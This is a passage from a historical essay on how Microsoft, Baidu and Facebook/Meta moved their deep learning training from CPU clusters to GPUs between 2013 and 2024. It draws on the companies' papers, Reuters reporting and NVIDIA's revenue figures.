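In 2013, after AlexNet's result was public, Microsoft's research division was building Project Adam, a training system that ran entirely on CPUs, while the Chinese search company Baidu started work on a cluster of GPU servers. Both companies later claimed records on ImageNet. Microsoft's researchers also argued that GPUs were the wrong tool for very large networks, and parts of that argument were correct.

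### How Project Adam worked

According to Microsoft's July 2014 post *On Welsh Corgis, Computer Vision, and the Power of Deep Learning*, the project began 18 months earlier. Its leader, Trishul Chilimbi, had a background in large computing systems, not machine learning, and had helped design the hardware and software behind the Bing search engine. *Project Adam* (Chilimbi, Suzue and colleagues, 2014) describes a cluster of 120 identical servers, each with two eight-core Xeons and two ten-gigabit network connections. Experiments used 90 of them for training, 20 as parameter servers and 10 to prepare images.

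Adam followed DistBelief's overall plan of asynchronous copies of the model and a parameter server. Its gains came from refining the details, starting inside each machine. Every processor core worked on a different image, and all the cores updated one shared set of weights without locks, which would have made each core wait its turn. As a result, a core sometimes overwrote another's update or calculated from a weight that had just changed, but the networks still learned, and training speed rose in proportion to the number of cores.

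The team also split each network so that a machine's share of the weights fit in the processor's cache. To deal with slow machines, Adam let a core start on another image while it waited for data. It also ended each pass through the training images once 75 percent of the copies of the network had finished, which made training up to 20 percent faster without hurting accuracy.

Another change moved part of the gradient calculation to the parameter servers. For one image, the gradient of a weight is the output of the unit at one end multiplied by the error at the other end. A fully connected layer with M inputs and N outputs has M × N gradients, but they can all be computed from M + N numbers. A training machine that has processed k images can therefore send k × (M + N) numbers instead of M × N gradients, and the parameter server does the multiplication.

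Adam's fully connected layers had 3,000 units each, so two of them were connected by nine million weights, or 36 MB. The outputs and errors for 100 images come to 600,000 numbers, or 2.4 MB, a fifteenth as much. The reduction shrinks as the number of images grows and disappears at 1,500. It applies only to data sent to the parameter servers, because the training machines still have to fetch the updated weights. But the parameter servers' processors had been underused while those in the training machines were busy, so having the servers calculate the updates also balanced the load. Convolutional layers have few weights, so Adam sent ordinary updates for them.

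### The record on 22,000 categories

Chilimbi's team ran its largest full test on all of ImageNet, which has about 22,000 categories. It took ten days on 62 machines: 48 for training, 10 as parameter servers and 4 as image servers. The network classified 29.8 percent of test images correctly with a single guess. Google's network had reached 13.6 percent, or 15.8 percent when first trained on YouTube frames. Chilimbi and colleagues report that Google needed 2,000 machines for a week to reach 13.6 percent, and that Adam passed that figure in one day.

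Microsoft's claim of 30 times fewer machines and twice the accuracy fairly summarizes the published results, though the gap in computing resources is about 23 times when measured in machine-days. Microsoft also wrote in its post that Google had used 16,000 computers for its cat experiment, but Google used 1,000 computers with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

The claim is much less informative about the two systems, because their networks differed. Adam's was laid out like AlexNet and, unlike Google's, reused its weights across the image. AlexNet had already beaten Google's network by 13 percentage points on the version of ImageNet with 10,000 categories, so a large part of Adam's gain probably came from its network design.

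Chilimbi and colleagues argue that size can't explain the difference, since a version of their network with 1.1 billion connections reached 24 percent and Google's had a similar number. But when a network reuses a weight at many positions, each use counts as a connection and adds arithmetic without adding a parameter, so two networks with similar numbers of connections can have very different numbers of parameters. For their 2016 paper *GeePS*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University rebuilt Adam's network from its published description. Their version had 2.4 billion connections but only about 118 million parameters (470 MB), roughly an eighth as many as Google's.

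Chilimbi's team also credited asynchronous training with improving accuracy. On the MNIST handwritten digits, Adam classified 99.63 percent correctly, compared with 99.39 percent when a single core trained the same network in strict order, a difference of 24 digits out of 10,000. They suggest that asynchronous updates add a little noise, which stops the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Synchronous training was too slow for them to repeat the test on ImageNet. But in 2016, Google's researchers found that older gradients made a digit network less accurate. Cui and colleagues found that on GPUs, synchronous training reached a given accuracy sooner.

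### Was Microsoft right about GPUs?

Chilimbi and colleagues accepted that GPUs worked well for a network that fit on two to four cards in one server. They objected to using GPUs for anything larger because of the slow links that had kept the Stanford group from using data parallelism. With such links, they argued, either the cards wait for new parameters, or the copies of the network exchange updates so rarely that training fails. They also thought that running a single copy, as Stanford did, could not process enough images in a reasonable time.

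This was a serious argument in 2014, and other measurements at Microsoft supported it. In *On Parallelizability of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Speech DNNs*, Seide, Fu and colleagues worked out how many GPUs could usefully share the training of a speech network with 46 million parameters. Splitting the network across cards helped only up to three GPUs in one server. Giving each card a full copy, with batches of 1,024 examples, didn't scale even to two. Adam was a working system built from servers that any data center could buy, and it held the record on the largest public image test. Andrew Ng, who by then worked for Baidu, was nevertheless surprised that it used no GPUs, according to the 2014 Wired article *Microsoft Challenges Google's Artificial Brain With 'Project Adam'*.

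Adam still used its processors poorly. At its highest published speed, with 88 training machines and 20 parameter servers, it trained 570 billion connections per second. Each connection takes about six operations per image, so the cluster sustained about 3.4 trillion operations per second. The training machines alone had a combined maximum of about 41 trillion, so they ran at about 8 percent of capacity. AlexNet's two GTX 580 gaming cards had sustained about one trillion, so Adam's 108 servers did about as much arithmetic per second as seven of those cards.

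Cui and colleagues tested the objection on servers with one K20C card each, from the same generation as the K20X that NVIDIA sold while Microsoft was building Adam. When they connected the cards through an existing parameter server written for CPUs, the cards were idle 65 percent of the time, much as Chilimbi's team had predicted. They then wrote a parameter server for GPUs, which cut the idle time to 8 percent by keeping a working copy of the parameters in each card's memory and exchanging updates in the background while the card calculates.

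With that software, four GPU servers trained faster than Adam's 108 machines. Sixteen such servers reached 13.6 percent accuracy in six hours, compared with a day for Adam. Each server's network connection carried about 12 gigabits per second in practice, not much more than one of Adam's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the Adam figures come from Microsoft's paper and the neural network is a reconstruction, but the 27-fold difference in machine count is large enough to allow for considerable error.

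Memory mattered less than Chilimbi's team had assumed. With 200 images per batch, the reconstructed network took up 3.67 GB, which fit on a 5 GB card. For networks that didn't fit, the new software kept most of the data in the server's main memory and moved each layer to the card shortly before the card needed it. Cui and colleagues trained a synthetic network with 20 GB of parameters this way. Microsoft had been right about the software available in 2014, but the cards and network links were already good enough for training on a GPU cluster.

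### Other Microsoft teams

Microsoft's speech researchers faced the same slow links, so they made the messages smaller. In *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent and Application to Data-Parallel Distributed Training*, Seide, Fu and colleagues (2014) cut each number in a gradient from 32 bits to one. For the 46 million parameters of their earlier example, that reduces a message from 184 MB to less than 6 MB.

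One bit can express only two values, so most of the information in each number is lost. The method works because each machine stores the difference between the value it meant to send and the value it sent, and adds that difference to the next gradient. Suppose the two values are +0.1 and −0.1 and the true gradient is 0.04 at every step. The machine first sends +0.1, which is 0.06 too much. At the second step it subtracts 0.06 from the gradient, gets −0.02 and sends −0.1, which leaves 0.08 unsent. At the third step it has 0.12 and sends +0.1. After three steps, the messages total 0.1 and the true gradients total 0.12. Seide and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy, and say that the smaller messages make it feasible to give fast GPUs full copies of a network.

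So in 2014 two groups in the same company were training large networks on different chips. A third, which worked on image recognition, came to draw more public attention than Adam. In February 2015 it reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent on the 1,000-category contest images, and in December it introduced residual networks, or ResNets, which became a standard design. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) describes training on batches of 256 images for up to 600,000 steps, or about 154 million images, using a procedure largely like AlexNet's. The description of that training doesn't name the chips, so the paper is weaker evidence of GPU use at Microsoft than the speech papers.

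As far as the published record shows, Adam never became a public product. In July 2014 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, described it to Wired as "embryonic". At the time, its only application was an internal phone app that identified objects in photographs, and Microsoft had no clear plan to release it. Microsoft was also discussing whether Adam would run more efficiently on field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, which it was already testing for Bing. The project's later history is poorly documented.

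### Baidu's cluster

Baidu dealt with the slow links by buying faster ones. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) describes Minwa, a machine that was part of a project begun in October 2013. Minwa had 36 servers, each with four NVIDIA K40m cards and a 56-gigabit InfiniBand connection, the type of link the Stanford group had used. The paper cites Stanford's three servers as a reason to choose GPUs.

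| | Project Adam | Minwa |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 120 | 36 |
| Processors that did the training | 240 Xeon CPUs | 144 K40m GPUs |
| Network connections per server | two of 10 Gb/s | one of 56 Gb/s |
| Combined peak speed (32-bit numbers) | about 55 trillion operations per second | about 600 trillion |
| How copies of the network stayed in step | asynchronous, with parameter servers | synchronous, cards exchange gradients directly |

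On Minwa, every card held a full copy of the network and worked on its own share of a batch. To combine the gradients without a parameter server, the software cut them into as many parts as there were cards. Each card collected a different part from all the others, added it up and sent the total back. For a network with 212.7 million weights, or about 0.85 GB, each card sends about 1.6 GB per step in a group of 16 and 1.7 GB in a group of 64, so adding cards barely increases the traffic per card. The cards also sent each layer's gradients as soon as they were ready, since the updated weights were not needed until the next forward pass.

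Wu and colleagues report that 64 GPUs processed images 47 times as fast as one. That figure can mislead because larger batches may need more passes through the data, so they also timed how long a network took to reach 80 percent accuracy. By that measure, 32 GPUs were 24.7 times as fast as one. Baidu was therefore getting good results from synchronous training on GPUs more than a year before Google published its comparison of synchronous and asynchronous training.

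Baidu's team used the speed to train on larger images. On the contest's validation images, a network trained on 256-by-256-pixel images had a top-5 error of 7.96 percent, and one trained on 512-by-512 images had 7.42 percent. Averaging the two networks' predictions lowered the error to 6.97 percent. By May 2015, a combination of six networks had reached 4.58 percent on the official test images, ahead of Google's 4.82 percent and Microsoft's 4.94 percent.

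Baidu withdrew that result later in 2015 because its team had submitted answers more often than the contest's rules allowed. A team that tests often enough can use the scores to choose and weight its networks, and so fit its entry to the test images. The 4.58 percent figure is therefore not usable as evidence. The speed measurements don't depend on the test images, so the withdrawal gives no reason to doubt them.

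### Deep Speech

Baidu's second effort came from its laboratory in Silicon Valley, where Ng had brought in Adam Coates, the lead author of the Stanford study. Bryan Catanzaro, who had worked on that study at NVIDIA, joined them. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) describes their speech system, which replaced the usual chain of hand-built stages with one network that turned sound directly into letters, helped by a separate model of which words tend to follow one another.

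Hannun and colleagues chose the network to suit the GPU. Only one of its five hidden layers was recurrent, because a recurrent layer has to work through a recording in order, which leaves most of a GPU's units idle. They also avoided the LSTM design that Google used for translation, because it needs extra calculations at every step. To keep the GPUs busy, they processed many recordings at once, ideally a thousand or more, after sorting them by length so that they would fit in one matrix.

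The recurrent layer processed each recording both forward and backward, which let the team split the work between two GPUs. One GPU ran forward through the first half while the other ran backward through the second half. When both reached the middle, they swapped one set of results and changed direction, so each finished the other's calculation within its own half. The GPUs needed to exchange data for this layer only once per recording.

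The system took a few hours to make a full pass over 2,300 hours of speech. At the rate of Google's speech group in 2012, the same pass would have taken more than five days, but Google used one older card per job, Baidu used several at a time, and the networks were different. Deep Speech got 16.0 percent of words wrong on a standard test of telephone conversations, the best published result at the time. On Baidu's own noisy recordings it got 19.1 percent wrong, compared with 30.5 percent for the best commercial system. Baidu built the second test itself, so the first is better evidence.

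A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reported that further work on the training software had made it seven times faster. Experiments that had taken weeks now took days, and the same approach worked for both English and Mandarin.

### Why the two companies chose differently

The number of servers each company already owned doesn't explain much about why Microsoft used CPUs and Baidu used GPUs. Wired reported that Adam's machines came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so Microsoft had CPU servers at hand. But Baidu ran a large search engine and must have owned many too, and it still bought GPUs. Adam also needed only 120 servers, few enough that Microsoft could have bought either kind of machine. Nobody seems to have published what either cluster cost, so we can't tell which company got more training for its money.

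The backgrounds and aims of the people who started each project are a better explanation. Chilimbi's team consisted of systems engineers who set out to show that ordinary CPU servers could train huge networks, against the advice of machine learning experts who expected the machines to spend their time waiting for one another. Research managers Yi-Min Wang and then Lee funded the work as a deliberately risky project. At Baidu, Ng, Coates and Catanzaro had already seen three GPU servers do what had taken Google 1,000 CPU servers. Greg Corrado, a Google researcher who had used both kinds of system, told Wired that the choice was "a matter of taste, company culture, and available resources", according to We Need More Science. Two companies are too few to separate these causes, and neither published an account of how it decided.

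Both clusters were for research, and neither shows what the companies used for the services that earned their money. Advertising, for instance, needed a different kind of network from image or speech recognition. Baidu's paper *Distributed Hierarchical GPU Parameter Server for Massive Scale Deep Learning Ads Systems* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains that networks for choosing advertisements can have terabytes of parameters, too many to fit in the memory of a GPU or even a whole server. Each example uses only a tiny fraction of those parameters, whereas Minwa was fast because its work was dense arithmetic. Five years after Minwa, Baidu's researchers were still working out how to train such networks on GPUs.

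## Facebook's main business moves off CPUs, 2015 to 2023

Like Baidu, Facebook had advertising networks that didn't fit on GPUs. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, began installing GPU servers widely in 2015, around the time Google's image researchers were leaving CPUs. But it ran most of its AI work on CPUs until 2022, according to an April 2023 Reuters investigation carried by the Cyprus Mail. Much of that work came from the networks that choose posts and advertisements, which use memory and arithmetic very differently from image networks.

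### GPUs for photos, CPUs for News Feed

In a hardware conference presentation, Facebook (2018) dated its first experiments with AI hardware to 2012. Big Sur, a server for NVIDIA's M40 cards, followed in 2015. Its successor, Big Basin, held eight faster cards, and engineers reported that it trained a standard image network almost 300 percent faster.

*Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) listed the chips each major service used for training and gave a rough scale of how much computing each service needed for inference, which ran almost entirely on CPUs.

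| Service | Trained on | Inference capacity (smallest services = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| News Feed (ranking posts) | CPUs | 100 |
| Search | both | 10 |
| Facer (recognizing faces) | both | 10 |
| Lumos (describing photos) | GPUs | 10 |
| Language translation | GPUs | 1 |
| Speech recognition | GPUs | 1 |
| Sigma (detecting spam and fraud) | CPUs | 1 |

News Feed accounts for about three quarters of the inference capacity in this list, and the three services that trained only on GPUs account for about 9 percent. The list omits advertising, which brought in nearly all of Facebook's revenue and used neural networks similar to News Feed's. Facebook had therefore adopted GPUs for the same kinds of network as Google and Microsoft, but those networks were a small part of its business.

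The location of Facebook's GPUs also favored CPUs for ranking. While GPUs were new to the company, it kept all its production GPUs in one data center region so that staff could learn to maintain them. This worked for image networks because Facebook stored copies of their training data in every region. But one training task for News Feed or advertising could read hundreds of terabytes, and the company was concentrating most of its data in a few regions that did not include the one with the GPUs. Hazelwood and her co-authors wrote that Facebook needed to spread out its GPUs, partly for this reason and partly because a disaster in that region could have left it without any production GPUs.

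### How a recommendation model uses memory

News Feed and advertising depend on recommendation models, which estimate how likely a user is to respond to a post or an ad. Some inputs are numbers, such as the hours since a friend posted, and go straight into dense layers. Others are identities, such as the pages a user follows, and are looked up in embedding tables. The table for pages has a row for each page, and each row holds perhaps 64 numbers that training adjusts.

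If a user follows 20 pages, the program fetches those 20 rows and adds them into one list of 64 numbers. It does the same for every other kind of identity, combines the lists with the plain numbers, and passes the result through additional dense layers to get a probability. The backward pass then changes only the fetched rows.

The tables can be very large. *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* (Acun, Murphy and colleagues, 2020) describes three models that Facebook was using. One had 127 identity inputs, with tables averaging 3.7 million rows each. If every row holds 64 four-byte numbers, the tables take up about 120 GB, and Acun and colleagues put the actual size in the hundreds of gigabytes. The eight GPUs in a Big Basin server had 128 or 256 GB of memory between them. An ordinary CPU server had 256 GB of main memory, and Facebook could add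 more servers whenever a table grew.

Reusing weights helped AlexNet fit on two GPUs, but a recommendation model can't reuse them as easily. Engineers can shrink a table by making several pages share a row, but the network then receives the same input for all of those pages, which may lower its accuracy.

The largest model in *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) had 12 trillion parameters but needed only about 5 million operations per example, compared with AlexNet's four billion per image. The recommendation model had tens of tables with 256 numbers in each row, and an average lookup fetched 20 rows. If it had 50 tables, one example used about 256,000 of the 12 trillion numbers, or one in 47 million.

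Lookups also do little arithmetic per byte of data, since adding a row to a running total takes only one operation for every four bytes. The V100, an NVIDIA card in later Big Basin servers, needs about 17 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, so lookups would leave more than 98 percent of its arithmetic capacity idle. Successive examples also use rows scattered across the tables, which makes it hard for any chip to load them in advance.

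GPUs could still be a good choice even when their arithmetic units sat idle. A V100 reads its own memory at 900 GB/s, about seven times the rate available to each CPU in Zion, a Facebook server from 2019, so GPUs should be faster even at lookups if the tables fit in their memory. *Optimizing Deep Learning Recommender Systems' Training On CPU Cluster Architectures* (2020) points out, however, that large models would require very many GPUs just to hold the tables. The alternative was to keep the tables elsewhere and send rows to the GPU over the slow links that had troubled every group since 2009.

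### Training on servers Facebook already had

Facebook trained its recommendation models on an asynchronous CPU system much like DistBelief, except that each training server copied only the dense layers, while the lookup tables stayed on the parameter servers. When engineers changed a model's inputs and its tables grew, they added parameter servers without changing the rest of the system.

The machines were cheap to use because Facebook needed them anyway. It sized its fleet for the busiest hours, and many servers stood idle when fewer people were online. Hazelwood and colleagues describe using this spare capacity for training as a major ongoing effort, so it is unclear how much training ran on it in 2018. But News Feed used the same type of server, with two CPUs and a large memory, for both training and inference, and it needed far more inference capacity than any other service. Its idle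 servers were therefore probably the best suited to training recommendation models.

Recommendation models also need frequent retraining. An image network can go months between training runs, but Facebook found that an advertising model was measurably worse at a day old than at an hour old. After the main training run, News Feed's model kept learning on CPUs from new data.

As Facebook trained more models, its spare servers covered less of the work. Acun and colleagues report that recommendation models took more than half of Facebook's AI training cycles in 2020, and that the computing capacity for training them had quadrupled in 18 months. At that rate Facebook had to buy machines specifically for training, so training on CPUs was no longer nearly free.

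### One GPU server against a CPU cluster

Acun and colleagues moved their three models from CPU clusters to a single Big Basin server. They tuned each version separately and compared how many examples per second each one processed.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the lookup tables | tens of GB | tens of GB | hundreds of GB |
| CPU servers in the original cluster | 14 | 36 | 16 |
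| Where the GPU version kept its tables | GPU memory | GPU memory | other servers |
| Speed of the GPU version (CPU cluster = 1) | 2.25 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Examples per unit of power (CPU cluster = 1) | 4.3 | 2.8 | 0.43 |

The GPU server was clearly better for the two smaller models. It was slightly slower than the CPU cluster on the second model, but the cluster used 36 servers. The third model's tables didn't fit in GPU memory, so the GPU server had to fetch rows over the network from CPU parameter servers. Adding more parameter servers didn't help much, because the GPU server's two CPUs couldn't copy the data fast enough. On this model, the GPU server used more than twice as much energy per example as the CPU cluster.

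GPUs also made it harder to keep the models accurate. The three models ran fastest with batches of 800 to 3,200 examples per GPU, compared with a typical batch of about 200 on CPUs. When engineers tuned the settings by hand, error grew with batch size. A loss of 0.1 percent in accuracy may be unacceptable in a model that ranks advertisements, though it would hardly matter in most image networks. Acun and colleagues solved the problem for the first two models with an automatic search for better settings, which took about a week, and the GPU versions were slightly more accurate than the originals. They did not attempt the search for the third model because it trained too slowly.

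So in 2020 Facebook had good technical reasons to keep its largest models on CPUs, but not all of its other models. Acun and colleagues cite gains that competitors were getting from accelerators. Google reported that its search and ranking models trained 14 times better on TPUs than on CPUs, and Baidu reported that its advertising system trained a 10-terabyte model twice as fast on GPUs. Facebook was already using GPUs heavily, too. *Datacenter-Scale Analysis and Optimization of GPU Machine Learning Workloads* (Wesolowski, Acun and colleagues, 2021) describes a "very large scale deployment of GPU servers" at the company. This is compatible with the Reuters finding that Facebook "largely" used CPUs until 2022, since inference for News Feed alone needed a huge number of machines.

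### ZionEX

By 2021 the largest models had outgrown the CPU system as well. Their dense layers had grown, so each example took more arithmetic, and their tables had reached terabytes. Facebook could respond only by adding training and parameter servers, which delayed asynchronous updates. Mudigere and colleagues report that these delays hurt accuracy, as they had in Google's tests.

Facebook had first tried to combine CPUs and GPUs in one machine. Zion had eight CPUs with up to 2 TB of main memory for the tables, and eight GPUs for the dense layers. A single server worked well, but Zion servers were hard to connect into a cluster because all traffic between them had to pass through the CPUs and then over the data center's shared network.

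ZionEX, the next design, gave every GPU its own 200-gigabit-per-second connection to a network that carried only training traffic. A server with eight GPUs could therefore send 1,600 gigabits per second to other servers. The CPU servers in Acun and colleagues' tests had 25 gigabits per second, and Big Basin had 100.

The fast network let Mudigere and colleagues put the whole model on GPUs and return to synchronous training. Their software, Neo, chose whether to put a whole table on one GPU, split a very large table by rows or columns across several, or copy a small table to all of them. Each GPU looked up rows in its own tables for every example in the batch, then sent the results to the GPUs that ran those examples through the dense layers. The calculation could not continue until every GPU had exchanged data with every other one, so the speed of this exchange limited the speed of training.

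GPU memory was still too small for the biggest model, whose 12 trillion parameters would take up 48 TB at four bytes each. The 16 test servers had 5 TB of GPU memory and 24 TB of main memory. Neo could store table entries with fewer bits and cache frequently used rows in GPU memory. A smaller model with 793 billion parameters, or 3.2 TB, could fit on the GPUs.

Mudigere and colleagues used the smaller model to compare ZionEX with the old system. With 128 of NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, ZionEX trained the model on 1.2 million examples per second, 40 times as many as a cluster of 15 CPU training servers and 45 parameter servers, and the model was at least as accurate. The paper's summary reports this speedup for the 12-trillion-parameter model, but the detailed comparison is for the smaller one.

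The result compares the two systems at the sizes Facebook could use, not the speeds of individual chips. Each ZionEX server did the work of about 150 CPU servers, but it also contained eight GPUs and four CPUs and needed an expensive network. Facebook couldn't enlarge the CPU cluster without losing accuracy, so there was no bigger one to compare. Mudigere and colleagues don't give the price or power use of either system, which a company choosing between them would need to know. The speedup still mattered a great deal to engineers who had been unable to train larger models at any price.

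### The rebuild of 2022

Facebook still ran most inference on CPUs and, like Google with its TPU, had designed its own chip for that work. According to two of Reuters' sources, the chip was in use by 2021, but CPUs paired with it were slower and less efficient than a GPU-based system. GPUs could also run more kinds of model. Meta declined to comment on the chip's performance.

Meta had planned to deploy the chip on a large scale in 2022. Executives cancelled the rollout and ordered billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA GPUs instead, according to one source. In September 2022 the new head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, wrote in an internal memo that the company had "a significant gap in our tooling, workflows and processes" for AI. Reuters' sources said the capacity shortage had slowed Meta's response to TikTok, whose recommendations were drawing away younger users, and to Apple's new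 privacy rules, which limited the data available for advertising.

The GPUs didn't suit Meta's data centers because they draw more power and give off more heat than CPUs, and have to sit close together on a fast network. According to Janardhan's memo and four sources, the buildings needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times as much network capacity, and Meta had to redesign them entirely. Meta paused or cancelled construction in four locations. The network figure is plausible, given that a ZionEX server had 16 times the network capacity of a Big Basin server and 64 times that of a CPU server.

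Reuters reported that the overhaul raised Meta's capital spending by about $4 billion a quarter, to nearly double its 2021 level. The increase in Meta's own accounts is somewhat smaller. Meta (2023) reported capital spending of $32.0 billion for 2022, and the same accounts imply $19.2 billion for 2021. That is an increase of about two thirds, or $3.2 billion a quarter on average and $3.7 billion in the fourth quarter. The totals include ordinary servers and buildings, so not all of the increase came from moving to GPUs.

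Meta kept designing its own chips. In *Reimagining Our Infrastructure for the AI Age* (May 2023), Janardhan presented MTIA, an accelerator for inference that Meta planned to use alongside GPUs. He also described a research cluster of 16,000 GPUs and a new data center design with liquid cooling and a network that could connect thousands of AI chips. Reuters' sources said a more ambitious chip, for both training and inference, would be ready around 2025.

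### What Meta wrote off

In the same period Meta closed offices and laid off thousands of employees, and it reported all of these costs together as restructuring. Its earnings releases break them down as follows, in millions of dollars.

| | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 2,295 | 2,506 | 4,801 |
| Layoffs | 975 | 1,170 | 2,145 |
| Data center assets | 1,341 | −224 | 1,117 |
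| Total | 4,611 | 3,452 | 8,063 |

The 2022 office figure includes a $413 million loss that Meta recorded in the third quarter. That amount matches the difference between its full-year and fourth-quarter lease charges. The data center figure is negative because Meta reversed part of the earlier charge (Meta, 2024).

Only the data center charge, 14 percent of the total, could be a cost of changing hardware. Meta attributed it to "a pivot towards a next generation data center design", which included canceling several projects. The company said the new design was more cost-efficient and would support both AI and other work, so it might have canceled some of the projects even without the GPUs. The net charge of $1.1 billion, about 3.5 percent of Meta's capital spending in 2022, is therefore an upper estimate of the published write-offs caused by the move to GPUs.

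The charge doesn't cover everything Meta lost. The company never published what it spent on the cancelled rollout of its inference chip, and no accounts separately list the cost of rewriting software or of responding slowly to TikTok. Reuters also counted more than a dozen executives who left during the reorganization.

The releases do not mention any write-off of CPU servers. On a follow-up call about its 2022 results, Meta said it had extended the useful lives of its CPU servers over the previous two years because newer CPUs offered smaller gains in performance. It was therefore keeping old servers longer while it bought GPUs. Its unfinished construction lost value instead, because a cluster of GPUs needs special power, cooling and network connections, while an ordinary server fits in many kinds of building.

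Redesigning the buildings lowered Meta's capital spending for a time. In February 2023 the company cut its forecast for the year by about $4 billion, citing lower construction costs under the new design, and it eventually spent $28.1 billion, less than in 2022.

### From recommendations to 350,000 GPUs

Meta placed its large GPU orders of 2022 before ChatGPT appeared that November. In February 2023 its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that "basically all of our AI capacity" was going to advertising, feeds and Reels short videos. Four sources told Reuters that the company had not prioritized generative AI products until after ChatGPT's release. The move off CPUs was well under way before language models became a major reason to buy GPUs.

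In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta planned to have 350,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs by the end of the year, about 22 times the number in the research cluster Janardhan had described eight months earlier. Two weeks later the company raised the top of its forecast for 2024 capital spending to $37 billion, citing the computing it might need for the next generations of AI research and products.

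## How long the change took and what set its pace

AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in September 2012. About two years later, Baidu was training large image and speech networks on GPUs. Google's image networks moved to GPUs after about three years, and Facebook's ranking models after eight to ten. Baidu and Facebook each have two rows in the table below because they moved image and speech networks years before the networks that choose advertisements or posts. Blank cells mark events that nobody seems to have dated.

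| Company and work | First GPU use in research | Last prominent CPU-trained result | Main training on accelerators | Inference on accelerators | Lag from September 2012 to main training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: speech, images, translation | 2011 | September 2014 (GoogLeNet) | by November 2015 | 2015 | about 3 years |
| Microsoft: speech, images | by 2012 | July 2014 (Project Adam) | | | |
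| Baidu: images, speech | October 2013 (start of project) | | by the end of 2014 | | about 2 years |
| Baidu: advertising | | | by 2020 | | up to 8 years |
| Facebook: photos, speech, translation | 2012 (first tests of AI hardware) | | from 2015 | after 2018 | about 3 years |
| Facebook: posts, advertising | | 2020 | 2020 to 2022 | 2022 or later | 8 to 10 years |

The dates marked "by" are the latest possible, because companies describe a system only after they have built it. The lag depends on which event counts as the change. Google's speech group was already training on GPUs when AlexNet won its contest in 2012, so it had no lag. The Google team that won the same contest two years later still used CPUs. The lag in the table runs to November 2015, when Google described training systems with thousands of GPUs.

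Google's inference moved at about the same time as its training. The company installed TPUs in 2015. According to NVIDIA's summary of a Wired article, Jeffrey Dean said when Google released TensorFlow that it also ran some services on GPUs.

Microsoft's row has the most gaps. NVIDIA (2016) reported that Microsoft had connected its deep learning toolkit, CNTK, to a service called Azure GPU Lab, and credited the combination with speech networks up to ten times faster than earlier ones. This gives a date for only one tool, so it doesn't show when Microsoft moved most of its training to GPUs.

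Four companies are a small sample, and all four prospered. A company that failed because it bought GPUs too early or stayed on CPUs too long would probably not have published a paper about it. Most of the dates come from the companies' own engineers, who tend to write about systems that worked, and some come from NVIDIA, which sold the GPUs.

NVIDIA's *2015 Annual Review* (2015) lists Facebook and Microsoft among the companies using GPUs for deep learning, and quotes Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, as saying, "Everyone in the deep learning business is using GPUs for training." Both companies did use GPUs, but neither statement shows how much of their work ran on them. Three years later Facebook was still training News Feed's models on CPUs, so LeCun was presumably thinking of researchers like himself.

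### NVIDIA's data center sales

NVIDIA's data center sales are a rough measure of the change across the industry. Its fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2013 ended four months after AlexNet's win.

| Fiscal year | Data center revenue |
|---|---|
| 2013 | |
| 2014 | nearly $200 million |
| 2015 | $300 million to $320 million (estimate) |
| 2016 | roughly $350 million (estimate) |
| 2017 | $830 million |
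| 2018 | $1,932 million |

NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Annual and Fourth Quarter Fiscal Year 2013 Results* reports that revenue from Tesla, the company's line of server cards, rose 36.5 percent in fiscal 2013, but it gives no dollar amount. *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026), which Our World in Data compiled from the company's reports, starts only in fiscal 2015. The 2014 figure comes from NVIDIA's *2014 Annual Review* (2014).

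The next two figures are estimates. NVIDIA's 2015 review gives growth of 53 percent for the market it called "HPC and cloud" (HPC is high-performance computing, mostly scientific) and 60 percent for its data center and cloud products. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on the Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2016 Results* puts the last quarter of fiscal 2016 at $97 million, up 18 percent from an implied $82 million the quarter before. The figures for 2017 and 2018 are in NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2018 Results*.

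NVIDIA's data center sales grew quickly from a small base, slowed, then more than doubled two years in a row. In the quarter that ended in January 2016, more than three years after AlexNet, they were only 10 percent higher than a year earlier. Two years later, quarterly sales were six times as high, at $606 million (Fortune, 2018). By then NVIDIA was selling its newest chips to data centers before gamers.

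Interest in deep learning grew much earlier than spending. NVIDIA's *2016 Annual Review* (2016) puts the number of organizations working with the company on deep learning at 100 in 2013, 1,549 in 2014 and 3,409 in 2015. The number more than doubled in 2015, while NVIDIA's data center revenue grew by perhaps 10 to 15 percent. Many of those organizations must have been trying the method out with a few GPUs, and "working with" is a loose category that NVIDIA had a commercial reason to apply broadly.

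The revenue figures are an imperfect measure of deep learning. They include supercomputers for science and cards that let office workers run design software remotely. NVIDIA's *FY2017 10-K Document* (2017), its annual filing with the US securities regulator, attributes even fiscal 2017's growth to cloud and virtualized computing as well as deep learning training. The figures also leave out gaming cards, which the Toronto and Stanford groups used for their best-known work.

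Even counting everything, sales over the five years to January 2018 came to about $3.6 billion, a ninth of what Meta spent on equipment and buildings in 2022. Companies could add accelerators on that scale without replacing their CPU servers.

### Contest entries and rented GPUs

Researchers often cite the share of ImageNet entries that used GPUs as a sign of how fast the field moved. The contest's organizers counted entries but don't seem to have published a count by type of chip. One organizer's summary of a talk, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, gives a record 123 entries from 36 teams in 2014. The usual source for GPU use is a chart from NVIDIA (2015), which shows the number of entries using GPUs growing every year.

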